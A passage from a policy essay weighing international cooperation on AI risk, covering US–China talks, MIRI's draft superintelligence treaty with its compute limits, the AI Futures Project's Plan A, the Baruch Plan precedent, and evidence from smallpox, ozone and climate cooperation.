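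Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead, and he saw no conflict between this and the military understanding. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep American leadership. The American position is therefore to cooperate on accidents and a few uses while competing on everything else. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips unresolved.

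The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that China has publicly welcomed the talks. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. Chinese state media and commentators were more suspicious before the September summit, saying that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race, according to Asia Times (2026). They expected more controls and thought these would push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient.

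A separate Chinese chip supply chain would make a later agreement on training harder to verify. Inspectors can track chips most easily while a few companies make nearly all of them, and they would have another set of factories to watch.

### Other countries

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", which each company can decide for itself. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text has no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Call mostly repeats what its leading companies had already promised, but it commits the signers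 to share warnings across borders, which neither a national law nor the US–China channel would require of them.

Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He can't bind countries to it, and the United States has opposed such plans. In September 2025 White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI.

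China is more willing than the United States to work through international institutions, including one of its own. Asia Times reports that it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Countries without leading AI developers would also suffer from an AI disaster, but they want access to AI and a vote on the rules as well, and a deal between Washington and Beijing might give them neither.

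### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed legal text comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their draft would stop the development of more capable general AI, potentially for decades, but let people keep using most existing AI.

In Article I of the draft, members promise not to build superintelligence, not to let anyone in their territory build it, and not to obstruct reasonable efforts to stop non-members. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for this ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who breaks its limits on AI development without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

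Article III sets up an Executive Council whose only members at first are the United States and China. A technical body does the daily work under a director whom the council appoints for four years and can recall. The council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions.

Article IV of the draft limits the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform).

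| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10<sup>24</sup> | Members ban it |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Less than 10<sup>22</sup> | Developers need no approval |

The limit for further training of existing models is lower, at 10<sup>23</sup> operations. These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training. The technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

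Under Article V, members have 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into facilities that they declare and open to inspectors. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>, so someone with a smaller group could break the main limit only very slowly. Members must also give two weeks' notice before moving chips and can't destroy old ones without supervision.

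The draft also restricts research on better algorithms, which is probably its most controversial part. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a permitted training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations three years from now would produce a model that takes 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> today. Members would check on researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

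Non-members would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and then disrupt the project by other means, possibly including force. A separate article provides for settling disputes first. The restrictions would last until researchers had a record of solving misalignment problems over several years.

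The vetoes protect each power from the other, but they could also weaken the agreement over time. If better algorithms made the training limit too loose, the director could tighten it for thirty days. After that, either country could block the change by withholding its consent. A government that regretted joining could therefore let the limits weaken as algorithms improved, without breaking any rule.

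A second difficulty is that the draft dates from November 2025. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop AI before it could automate AI research, and warned that if such systems already existed, an agreement would have to control running them as well as training them. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading labs. A treaty written today would probably have to control both, which would be more invasive than controlling training alone.

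Scher and colleagues accept that governments lack the political will for such an agreement, and suggest beginning with transparency and small steps to build confidence. They also list the agreement's drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, leaked secrets and the loss of the American lead. Taiwan's chip factories pose a diplomatic problem because China claims the island. The draft addresses this by copying an existing arrangement under which Taiwan admits nuclear inspectors without having joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

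### Slowing down without stopping

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) describes an agreement under which AI keeps advancing, but more slowly. In this detailed scenario, which the group offers as a recommendation, action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group thinks people can't hold off superintelligence for good but can slow it until the world is ready, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

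*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) summarizes the plan's main terms. Under the plan, the two governments track 98.5% of AI chips and keep them at audited "whitesites". AI advances quickly in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s the two countries pause at models about as capable as human geniuses and use the time for alignment research. They then deploy millions of these models. The plan allows one to two years to develop verification methods, and assumes that no one can build up large amounts of computing power that inspectors can't track for about ten years.

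In *5 Plan A scenarios*, the plan makes the deal hard to break by placing chips in countries outside the agreement, where both powers' militaries can threaten them. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* calls this method "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", which suggests that a country that cheated could expect to lose the computing power it relied on. In the same scenario, the United States pays its citizens a dividend as unemployment rises, and people eventually hand control to AI systems once they are certain the systems are aligned. Someone could accept the slowdown but reject this last step.

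If the world had 20 million AI chips, the 1.5% that nobody tracks would amount to 300,000. Scher and colleagues warn that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips as well as their share of the total, and a large training run needs only thousands. Hidden chips matter more under a complete halt, when a secret project could overtake everyone. Under Plan A, each country's half of the declared chips would outnumber the hidden ones by more than 30 to one, so a secret project would have trouble getting ahead. But if it skipped safety work, it could still cause a disaster without taking the lead.

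Critics of Plan A have focused on politics. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how governments would see what chips are doing but gives them no procedure for deciding what to allow. American and Chinese experts might study the same model and disagree about whether it is safe enough to deploy. The MIRI draft gives each country a veto, which may produce deadlock but at least settles what happens next. Plan A would need a rule for such disagreements, especially when the two countries have to agree on when to end the pause.

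Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that monitoring can reveal a breach but can't give a state a reason to keep the deal as technology, leaders and relative power change. This is the commitment problem again. The threat to destroy chips partly addresses it, because each side could punish the other without a court. The threat would work less well if one side learned to protect its chips, or if its leaders doubted that the other would risk war by attacking them. Friedman also argues that calling the system "trustless" is misleading, since each side must still trust the inspectors, their equipment and the rules for judging evidence.

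*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (80,000 Hours, 2026) presents reversibility as a central aim of the plan. Reversibility is an advantage over a race because governments could respond to bad news by reversing course. But the longer an economy depends on millions of AI workers, the more it would cost to switch them off.

### Joint research and an inspection agency

States could share the work of making AI safe without limiting anyone's development of it. CERN, the European physics laboratory, is the usual model. Its members pay for equipment that few could afford alone and publish the results. Members of a similar laboratory for AI safety would give up only some money and perhaps a few researchers. The laboratory could give rival governments a common view of the danger, but it wouldn't stop any of them from racing to develop AI.

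*Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes a stricter version in which only the shared laboratory could build the most advanced AI. This would prevent a race between members, but they would have to close or merge their own leading projects and agree on who could use the results. The joint lab that Goldstein and Salib propose would require less of its members, since each country would receive its own copy of the models and other labs could continue. Countries could therefore join more easily, but they could also break the agreement more easily.

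An inspection agency would leave development to companies and check that they followed common rules. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an imperfect model for an AI agency. It mostly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the first five countries to build them accept inspections only voluntarily. An AI agency would be of little use unless it inspected the strongest powers. The IAEA also can't punish a country itself, but can refer it to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. In the 1980s, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors visited the sites it had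 declared, so an AI agency would need the right to inspect undeclared sites too.

Any such body would have to work inside very different political systems. *Local detours on a narrow path* argues that *A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would struggle in China because it relies on unrealistic assumptions about how one-party states work. A national regulator that can overrule the government may be realistic in a country with independent courts. In China, the Communist Party has authority over both the regulator and the courts, so foreign governments would probably want evidence from their own inspectors.

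### How the Baruch Plan failed

States have tried before to put a dangerous technology under a world authority. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international body that would own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines onwards. It could inspect any country and license harmless research. States that broke the rules could not veto their punishment. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of those it had, but only after the system of control was working.

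Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and work out the controls afterwards. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto.

Each proposal left the other side exposed if the process broke down halfway. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Even if Baruch's plan had been completed, American scientists would still have known how to make a bomb, while Soviet scientists would not have.

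In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. A different order of steps might not have saved the plan, since Stalin had made building a bomb a priority in 1945 and may never have meant to give it up. But the order in the plan gave each government a good reason to refuse, whatever its intentions.

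An AI agreement could reduce this problem by having both sides act in small steps. Suppose each country has 100 data centres to open to inspectors. If one country opens all of them first, the other can inspect them and then back out. If they take turns opening ten, neither is ever more than ten ahead. The MIRI draft has the two countries declare their chips over the same 120 days, which is fairer than either order proposed in 1946. However, its ban on large training runs would apply from the start, so for up to four months each side would have to obey the ban without knowing where all the other's chips were.

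Knowledge is hard to give up in steps. The MIRI draft agreement lets countries keep using models they have already trained, so if the United States or China had the best models when it took effect, that country would keep an advantage the other could not legally match. China might see an American lead much as the Soviet Union saw the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. The agreement could be more attractive to the country that was behind if the leader shared some of its models.

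Rufo Guerreschi leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which is trying to persuade people close to Trump that he should seek a global AI treaty with China. The original Baruch Plan is useful mainly as a warning about which countries an agreement's first step puts at risk.

### Whether enforcement could become tyranny

A body that could stop anyone from building superintelligence would need information about the world's computers and the power to act on it. Whoever controlled that body might use both for other purposes. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a world government would make totalitarian rule more likely to last, because people living under it would have no freer country to compare it with. Unlike a bad national government, a bad world authority would have no neighbours or rivals, and advanced AI might help it detect opposition.

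Readers raised a similar objection to Plan A, and some called it a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects that objection. It retells a story about a Washington insider who would suggest a regulation he considered obvious, and people from the technology industry would insist that only a world dictatorship could enforce it. Governments already inspect nuclear plants and control exports of sensitive technology without becoming dictatorships. Very few people own more than 16 H100s, so a rule about large groups of chips would affect companies and governments far more than private citizens.

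Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse chip tracking and the monitoring of researchers, but think the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This argument depends on superintelligence being both possible and controllable. Someone who doubts either would see these measures as a definite increase in government power in exchange for protection against something that may never happen.

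Their draft contains several safeguards. The council can recall the director, and the director's emergency changes expire after thirty days unless both members approve them. Inspectors can't take data or storage devices away from a training site, and the technical body must log who sees sensitive material. More generally, Scher and colleagues recommend narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries. Plan A would add "radical transparency", so that people outside AI companies can understand how developers train their systems.

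These measures do more to stop the United States and China from dominating each other than to protect other countries. If the two council members agreed, they could deny chips to India or Brazil, or treat an ordinary commercial rival as a danger to humanity. The draft lets the council add members. More members with vetoes would make such abuse harder, but they would also slow the response to a real threat. Another option is to let courts or a wider assembly of members review decisions after an emergency.

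The restrictions on research worry some people who would accept rules about chips, because a government that can punish someone for publishing an algorithm could use the same power to suppress other ideas. The draft restricts only work that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification, but researchers would disagree about which work that includes. Removing the restrictions wouldn't necessarily leave people freer in the long run. If algorithms kept improving until ordinary home computers could train dangerous systems, governments would have to monitor those computers or give up on enforcing the agreement. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

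## Whether cooperation on other global problems helps with AI

Premise 3 is that rivals who get used to working together, even on disease or climate change, become more likely to agree on AI, and to do so soon enough to help. Washington and Beijing could still sign an AI agreement while at odds over everything else.

### Tomasik's argument

In his 2013 Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik began by predicting that governments would probably build artificial general intelligence first, or at least take control of the companies building it. He doubted that a powerful military would leave the technology in private hands indefinitely. The US government is often slow with computers, but it ran the Manhattan Project and created ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Tomasik acknowledged that a private project might avoid government control by succeeding unexpectedly, staying hidden, or moving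 to a country that would protect it.

If governments build AI, hostility between them could make them more likely to skimp on safety, use the AI as a weapon, or build it to serve only their own side. Some researchers hoped for an AI that would act on what all of humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer, but Tomasik doubted that a government in a cold war would agree to include its enemy's wishes.

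Thirteen years later, companies still build the leading systems. Much of the restraint that would help now is therefore among American companies, and better relations with China would affect it only indirectly. Better relations matter more once an American slowdown depends on what China does.

Some of Tomasik's proposed remedies deal with arms races directly, such as better verification, stronger non-proliferation treaties and research on what causes the races. Others would change international politics as a whole, through stronger institutions, more trade and democracy, less nationalism and, in the long run, some form of global governance. He noted that if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won, there would be no point in racing. This corresponds to zero enmity in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

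He was unsure whether any of this was a good use of charitable money. Many people already work for world peace, so he saw no reason to expect cheap opportunities that everyone else had missed, though he thought nuclear non-proliferation was relatively underfunded. He suspected that technical research on AI safety had a higher expected value. He recommended this work mainly to donors who didn't want to fund that research and might prefer a more mainstream cause.

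Tomasik took seriously a friend's warning that talk of an AI race might start one by persuading governments that AI was worth racing for. The philosopher David Chalmers had asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the US military might try to prevent advanced AI because of its dangers. They thought it wouldn't, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. Tomasik suggested that if open discussion proved harmful, people could promote international cooperation for its other benefits without mentioning AI.

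On balance, Tomasik thought discussion was fairly safe. He reasoned that the basic idea was already in popular films, that governments can't design checks on a technology they don't understand, and that governments that saw the problem decades ahead would have time to negotiate before they panicked. Secrecy is no longer an option. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period". But governments no longer have decades to prepare, and that time was the most hopeful part of Tomasik's answer.

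His essay doesn't explain in detail how cooperation on one problem would help with another. It might help by building trust between governments, creating institutions they can reuse, giving negotiators experience, or producing deals that tie one issue to another.

### Trust between governments

In the stag hunt with a 50% chance of disaster, a side had to be 80% sure that its rival would pause before it would pause too. If work on other problems raised its confidence from 75% to 85%, it would pause, but a rise from 40% to 50% would not change its decision. Years of cooperation could therefore build trust without changing what either side decides about AI.

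The campaign against smallpox is a good test, because the United States and the Soviet Union worked on it together at the height of their rivalry. The Soviet Union proposed worldwide eradication in 1958 and donated huge amounts of vaccine. An American doctor, Donald Henderson, led the intensified campaign that began in 1967, during the Vietnam War. Nobody has caught the disease naturally since 1977.

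Yet the Soviet Union was developing smallpox as a weapon at the same time. Ken Alibek, a former Biopreparat official, later said that the country kept tons of the virus. Soviet doctors and diplomats may have been sincere, but anyone who took their work as a sign that Moscow would comply with the Biological Weapons Convention would have been wrong.

Cases involving friendlier countries are hard to interpret. Countries that cooperate on many things usually already get along, so their joint projects may be a result of trust rather than its cause.

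### Institutions that governments can reuse

In the 1940s the political theorist David Mitrany argued that states should start by cooperating on practical tasks, such as transport and health, and let the habit of working together spread, an idea known as functionalism. Ernst Haas developed a version of it in the 1950s based on the European Coal and Steel Community. He expected cooperation in one industry to create pressure for cooperation in others.

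Western Europe is the strongest case for the theory. The six countries that put their coal and steel under a joint authority in 1952 now share a market and a currency. But cooperation spread much more easily to trade than to defence, and the French parliament rejected a plan for a European army in 1954. Haas later lost confidence in the theory. The six were also democracies that faced a common enemy and had American protection, so cooperation on coal and steel can't fully explain their later integration.

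In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett points out that each step in European integration was voluntary and that members can still leave. He thinks they stay because they have already invested so much in integration. The United States and China have built no joint institutions on that scale.

India and Pakistan are a less encouraging example. They shared the rivers of the Indus basin under a 1960 treaty through several wars, and their engineers kept exchanging data. This cooperation never led to a settlement over Kashmir, and India suspended the treaty in April 2025 after gunmen killed 26 people there.

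Peace in one place can make other work possible. The preface to *Cross-Cutting Issues* suggests that the world may have eradicated smallpox only because of a break in Sudan's long civil war. But the break would have helped by giving vaccinators access, which is different from governments learning to cooperate.

Existing institutions may also be poorly suited to a new danger. When SARS broke out in China, the international health rules required governments to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report it. The disease spread around the world within weeks. An AI incident channel modelled on an older agreement could have a similar gap.

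Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, expect that governments may have to change existing international bodies substantially to deal with AI, or create new ones. They also observe that safety rules for nuclear plants, aviation and food were national before they became international. If AI follows the same path, its international rules are more likely to grow out of national AI laws than out of the institutions for climate or health.

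Governments can still borrow parts of earlier agreements. The smallpox campaign used the World Health Organization's existing scale to decide what each country should pay, and MIRI's draft treaty copies an arrangement for nuclear inspections in Taiwan. This takes legal skill and a model to copy, but it doesn't depend on expanding cooperation on health or nuclear energy now.

### What negotiators learn

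Diplomats learn from earlier talks, but sometimes they learn the wrong lesson. Negotiators on the ozone layer began with a general convention in 1985 and added binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Climate negotiators followed the same sequence, with a convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but did not reproduce the incentives that made Montreal work. Kyoto gave important countries little reason to join and, in Barrett's judgment, gave those that did join virtually no incentive to comply.

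Other lessons are more useful. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes two experiments in which groups had to pool enough money to avoid a large loss. In one, a computer made three poor players pay the maximum for three rounds while three rich players paid nothing. The groups kept to this pattern once players could choose their own payments. When players could announce what they intended to pay, the rich could signal that they would make up the difference, and groups avoided the loss much more often. In the other experiment, an intermediate target halfway through the game modestly raised the success rate.

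An AI negotiator could use both devices now. Skill is probably the easiest of the four things to carry over. That makes it a weak reason to fund other negotiations, because a government that wants experienced people for AI talks can hire them.

Poorer countries may be an exception. *Cross-Cutting Issues* reports that most developing countries lack the capacity to take part properly in negotiations on global problems. Training their diplomats for climate or health talks could therefore also give them more of a say on AI.

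### Deals that tie issues together

In the payoff example with a 15% chance of disaster, a side that races while its rival pauses gains 26.5 over mutual pausing. If the two sides also had a trade agreement worth 30 to each, and a side that raced would lose it, each would do better to pause when the other pauses. Tying trade to pausing in this way works even in a prisoner's dilemma, where trust does not. The more two countries gain from their relationship as a whole, the more either stands to lose by cheating.

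The Montreal Protocol is the best example. It phases out chemicals that thin the ozone layer and were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Members restrict trade in these chemicals with countries that haven't joined. From 1990 members also compensated developing countries for the extra cost of complying, so those countries could avoid the trade restrictions by joining and lose nothing. *Earth stewardship* describes a similar climate proposal by the economist William Nordhaus, in which members would give each other trade benefits that outsiders don't get.

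As with other sanctions, the threat works only if rivals believe it. In Barrett's example, some of the countries that use the euro broke their shared budget rules in 2003, and the others did not carry out the agreed punishment. Penalties can also do damage. When a country breaks World Trade Organization rules, other members usually punish it by restricting trade with it, so enforcing free trade can produce more protectionism.

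The United States also already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it can't threaten to impose that penalty. It could offer to lift the restrictions in return for a pause, but the chips would help China race if the agreement collapsed.

### Total effort, best effort and weakest link

Problems that governments have solved together may also have been easier than AI. Safety from a global disaster is a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it and one person's benefit leaves no less for others, so each country would like the others to pay for it. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods shows that the difficulty of cooperating depends on how countries' efforts combine.

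The harm from greenhouse gases depends on total emissions. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so each country is tempted to leave the cuts to others. Developing a new vaccine depends on the best single effort. An American charity paid for the research behind the polio vaccines, and the whole world uses them. Eradicating a disease depends on the least successful country, because one country that fails to eliminate it can reinfect the rest.

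Smallpox was not the hardest global problem in economic terms, even though weakest-link problems like it sound the hardest. International aid to the campaign came to about $98 million, and eradication saved the world some $1.35 billion a year. At a 3% discount rate, those savings are worth $45 billion, or 459 times the aid. Most importantly, the last country with smallpox would gain by getting rid of it, since it could then stop vaccinating. Barrett's analysis suggests that governments needed coordination and some money for the poorest countries, but nobody had to force them to cooperate.

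Blomquist and colleagues argue that AI safety includes problems of each type. A breakthrough in proving that software is safe would depend on the best single effort. Common standards for testing depend on wide participation, because developers may otherwise move to wherever the rules are loosest. Monitoring is a weakest-link problem because it has to reach every place where people build or use dangerous systems.

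The risk of losing control of AI seems to depend most on the least careful developer. Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster, or about 10% overall. If nine of them remove the danger completely, but the tenth takes more risks to get ahead and raises its own chance to 10%, the overall risk is still about 10%.

The last country with smallpox had every reason to eradicate it, but the last AI developer still racing has an incentive to continue, because it faces less competition for an enormous prize. We can therefore learn little from experience with disease about how to persuade such a holdout.

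Safety research needs less cooperation, because one rich country may pay for it out of self-interest and let others copy the results. The country still has to be willing to share them, which Blomquist and colleagues think is less likely when a safety method also makes AI more capable.

Cooperation on AI is easier than cooperation on the climate in one respect, because few countries can build the most advanced systems. Barrett shows that two countries can often enforce a deal by threatening to stop cooperating. If Canada pollutes the Great Lakes, the United States can credibly threaten to do the same. When 190 countries share a problem, most will keep cooperating after one leaves, so the country that leaves loses little. Other countries carried out the Kyoto Protocol even after the United States refused to join.

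### Experiments with an uncertain danger line

Fear of a catastrophe can sustain an agreement if people know roughly where the danger begins. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this with 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to twenty poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. Ten of the chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Each chip bought paid every group member €0.05. If the group bought too few, every member lost €15.

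Some groups knew they needed exactly 150 chips. Others knew only a range, and a computer drew the number after they had finished. Players first announced how many chips they would buy, then chose in private.

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least as many chips as they had promised |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
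| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

The six other groups in the second row each had at least a 30% chance of escaping. In the last three rows, only one of the thirty groups had any chance of escaping, and it was 7%.

Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a sharp break between the second row and the third. An expensive chip costs its buyer a net €0.95, because €0.05 comes back. If the range is 10 chips wide, one more chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50. If the range is 20 chips wide, it is worth only €0.75, so a selfish player keeps the money. The break comes at a width of 15/0.95, or about 16 chips.

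Uncertainty about the size of the loss did much less harm to cooperation. In an earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups could still cooperate when they didn't know exactly how bad the catastrophe would be.

Scientists may learn more as the danger approaches. Hurlstone and colleagues had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and would lose 90% of whatever remained if the group's total contributions fell below a threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly received a warning that narrowed the range.

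If the threshold were $120, 90% of the groups that knew it from the start would have contributed enough, compared with 30% of those that never learned more about it. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–$156 raised the share only to 40%. Narrowing it to $108–$132 raised the share to 70%, but with ten groups in each condition, this improvement was not statistically significant. Even after the narrower warning, only two of the ten groups contributed the $132 that would have made them completely safe, or just $22 per player.

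Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before loss of control becomes likely, so AI seems to belong with the wide ranges, but the stakes are also higher. If each player in Barrett and Dannenberg's game had stood to lose €100 instead of €15, the break would have come at a width of about 105 chips, and by their theory even the groups in the last row could have cooperated. A government that feared extinction might therefore hold back despite great uncertainty, though it probably wouldn't if it expected only a costly accident.

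The experiments also cast doubt on whether trust carries over from one problem to another. The students came from the same university and played nearly the same game, yet the share who kept their word fell from 98% to 18% as the incentives changed. A government's record on an easy problem may be a similarly poor guide to its behavior on a hard one. Research that reduced uncertainty about AI might help cooperation more than a general improvement in relations.

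### What past treaties restrained

Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, cites the ozone layer, infectious disease, climate change and nuclear proliferation as evidence that states with very different worldviews can tackle shared threats. He thinks a shared perception of danger may be enough to get even rivals to negotiate. If he's right, this supports premise 2 more than premise 3, because governments that cooperate whenever they are frightened enough don't need practice on other problems first.

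His precedents also vary a great deal. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments have been phasing out almost 100 chemicals. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists reasons why this was easier than it looks. People could understand the danger of skin cancer, and scientists agreed on the cause. The benefits were so large that some powerful countries would have gained by acting alone. Industry also had reasonable substitutes for the chemicals, whereas a country that gives up a lead in AI has no such substitute for it.

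Climate agreements have lacked most of these advantages. Decades of climate diplomacy have given governments plenty of practice in negotiating but little in giving up things they want. *Pessimism and Optimism in the Debate on Climate Change* quotes a description of Kyoto as "a largely ineffective treaty" and notes that global emissions rose despite all the conferences.

Nuclear arms control is a closer parallel to AI, since it also required rivals to limit a source of power. Ted Greenwood, whom Tomasik quotes in his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, reviewed its record in 1986. He found no agreement that had held back a technological change the United States wanted and could have pursued while the agreement lasted. At most, the SALT II treaty of 1979 may have kept the Soviet Union from putting more warheads on its existing missiles. Greenwood thought the INF Treaty, signed in 1987, was more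 significant, but even that treaty banned one use of a known technology and did not stop any new technology.

This finding is the strongest historical evidence against an AI treaty, though Greenwood's test may miss some successes. A state often wants a weapon mainly because its rival might get it. If an agreement removes that fear, the state may stop wanting the weapon, and the treaty will appear to have restrained nothing. A successful agreement would work this way in a stag hunt. The finding is stronger evidence against agreements in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side still wants to race after its rival has stopped.

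Most nuclear treaties also left both countries with more than enough weapons to deter an attack. A limit on AI training would require them to forgo AI systems that neither has built yet and whose value they can only guess.

### When other disputes spoil AI talks

Anger over one issue can spread to others, just as goodwill may. In August 2022 China suspended climate talks with the United States and cancelled several military meetings because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

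AI talks have so far been less easily disrupted. Four months after that second suspension, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and in November 2026 the Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the US tightened its chip controls. But neither required much of either side. A government making real sacrifices to keep an AI agreement might welcome an excuse to leave it.

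Tying issues together makes this danger worse. An AI agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has an 86% chance of lasting three years. If it would also collapse along with a trade deal or a climate deal, each with a 10% chance of failing in any year, that chance falls to 46%. Linking issues can deter cheating on AI, but only by making the AI agreement depend on other things going well. One compromise is to let a breach of the AI agreement put trade at risk while promising that a quarrel over trade won't interrupt AI inspections, though a government might not keep that promise during a crisis over Taiwan.

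### Whether there is enough time

Even the successes took a long time. Chemists warned about the ozone layer in 1974, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol thirteen years later. Eradicating smallpox took nineteen years from the Soviet proposal to the last natural case. Nearly half a century passed between the European Coal and Steel Community and the euro. But many forecasts put AI that can replace top researchers only a few years away, and the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing to delay it.

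Suppose a programme of general cooperation would raise the chance of an AI agreement by ten percentage points, but only after fifteen years. If there is a 90% chance that advanced AI arrives sooner, the programme's expected benefit is only one point. A smaller effort aimed directly at AI might add three points within two years. With a 30% chance that AI arrives before then, its expected benefit is about two points. To match that, the general programme would have to raise the chance of an agreement by several times as much as the direct effort does.

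Political relations can change faster than institutions do. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and signed the INF Treaty in 1987. But that change came from a new leader with new aims, which outsiders can't easily bring about. Protecting existing channels, such as military hotlines and contacts between scientists, is more practical than building new institutions.

If a limited agreement on AI gave the world ten more years, as Plan A is meant to, slower kinds of cooperation would have time to produce results and might help the agreement last. General cooperation is therefore more useful as a complement to an AI agreement than as a way of reaching one.

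Some joint work could build trust and also deal with AI directly. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) concludes that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable for the United States and China to do together. If their engineers spent two years designing inspection equipment together, the governments would have the equipment even if they trusted each other no more than before.

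## Staying ahead or deterring rivals as alternatives to cooperation

A government that doubts its rivals would keep an agreement might prefer a strategy that doesn't need one. It could try to get far enough ahead to have time to be careful, or threaten to sabotage any rival that seems about to dominate it. Premise 4 is that cooperation compares well with such alternatives and is worth its drawbacks, including a longer wait for the benefits of AI.

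### The case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American lead in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, mainly in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a similar case with newer evidence. Their shared argument runs roughly as follows:

- Whoever leads in AI will gain a large military advantage, perhaps a decisive one.
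- This advantage would be far more dangerous in the hands of an authoritarian government than in those of a democracy.
- The United States and its allies can build and keep a lead of a year or more.
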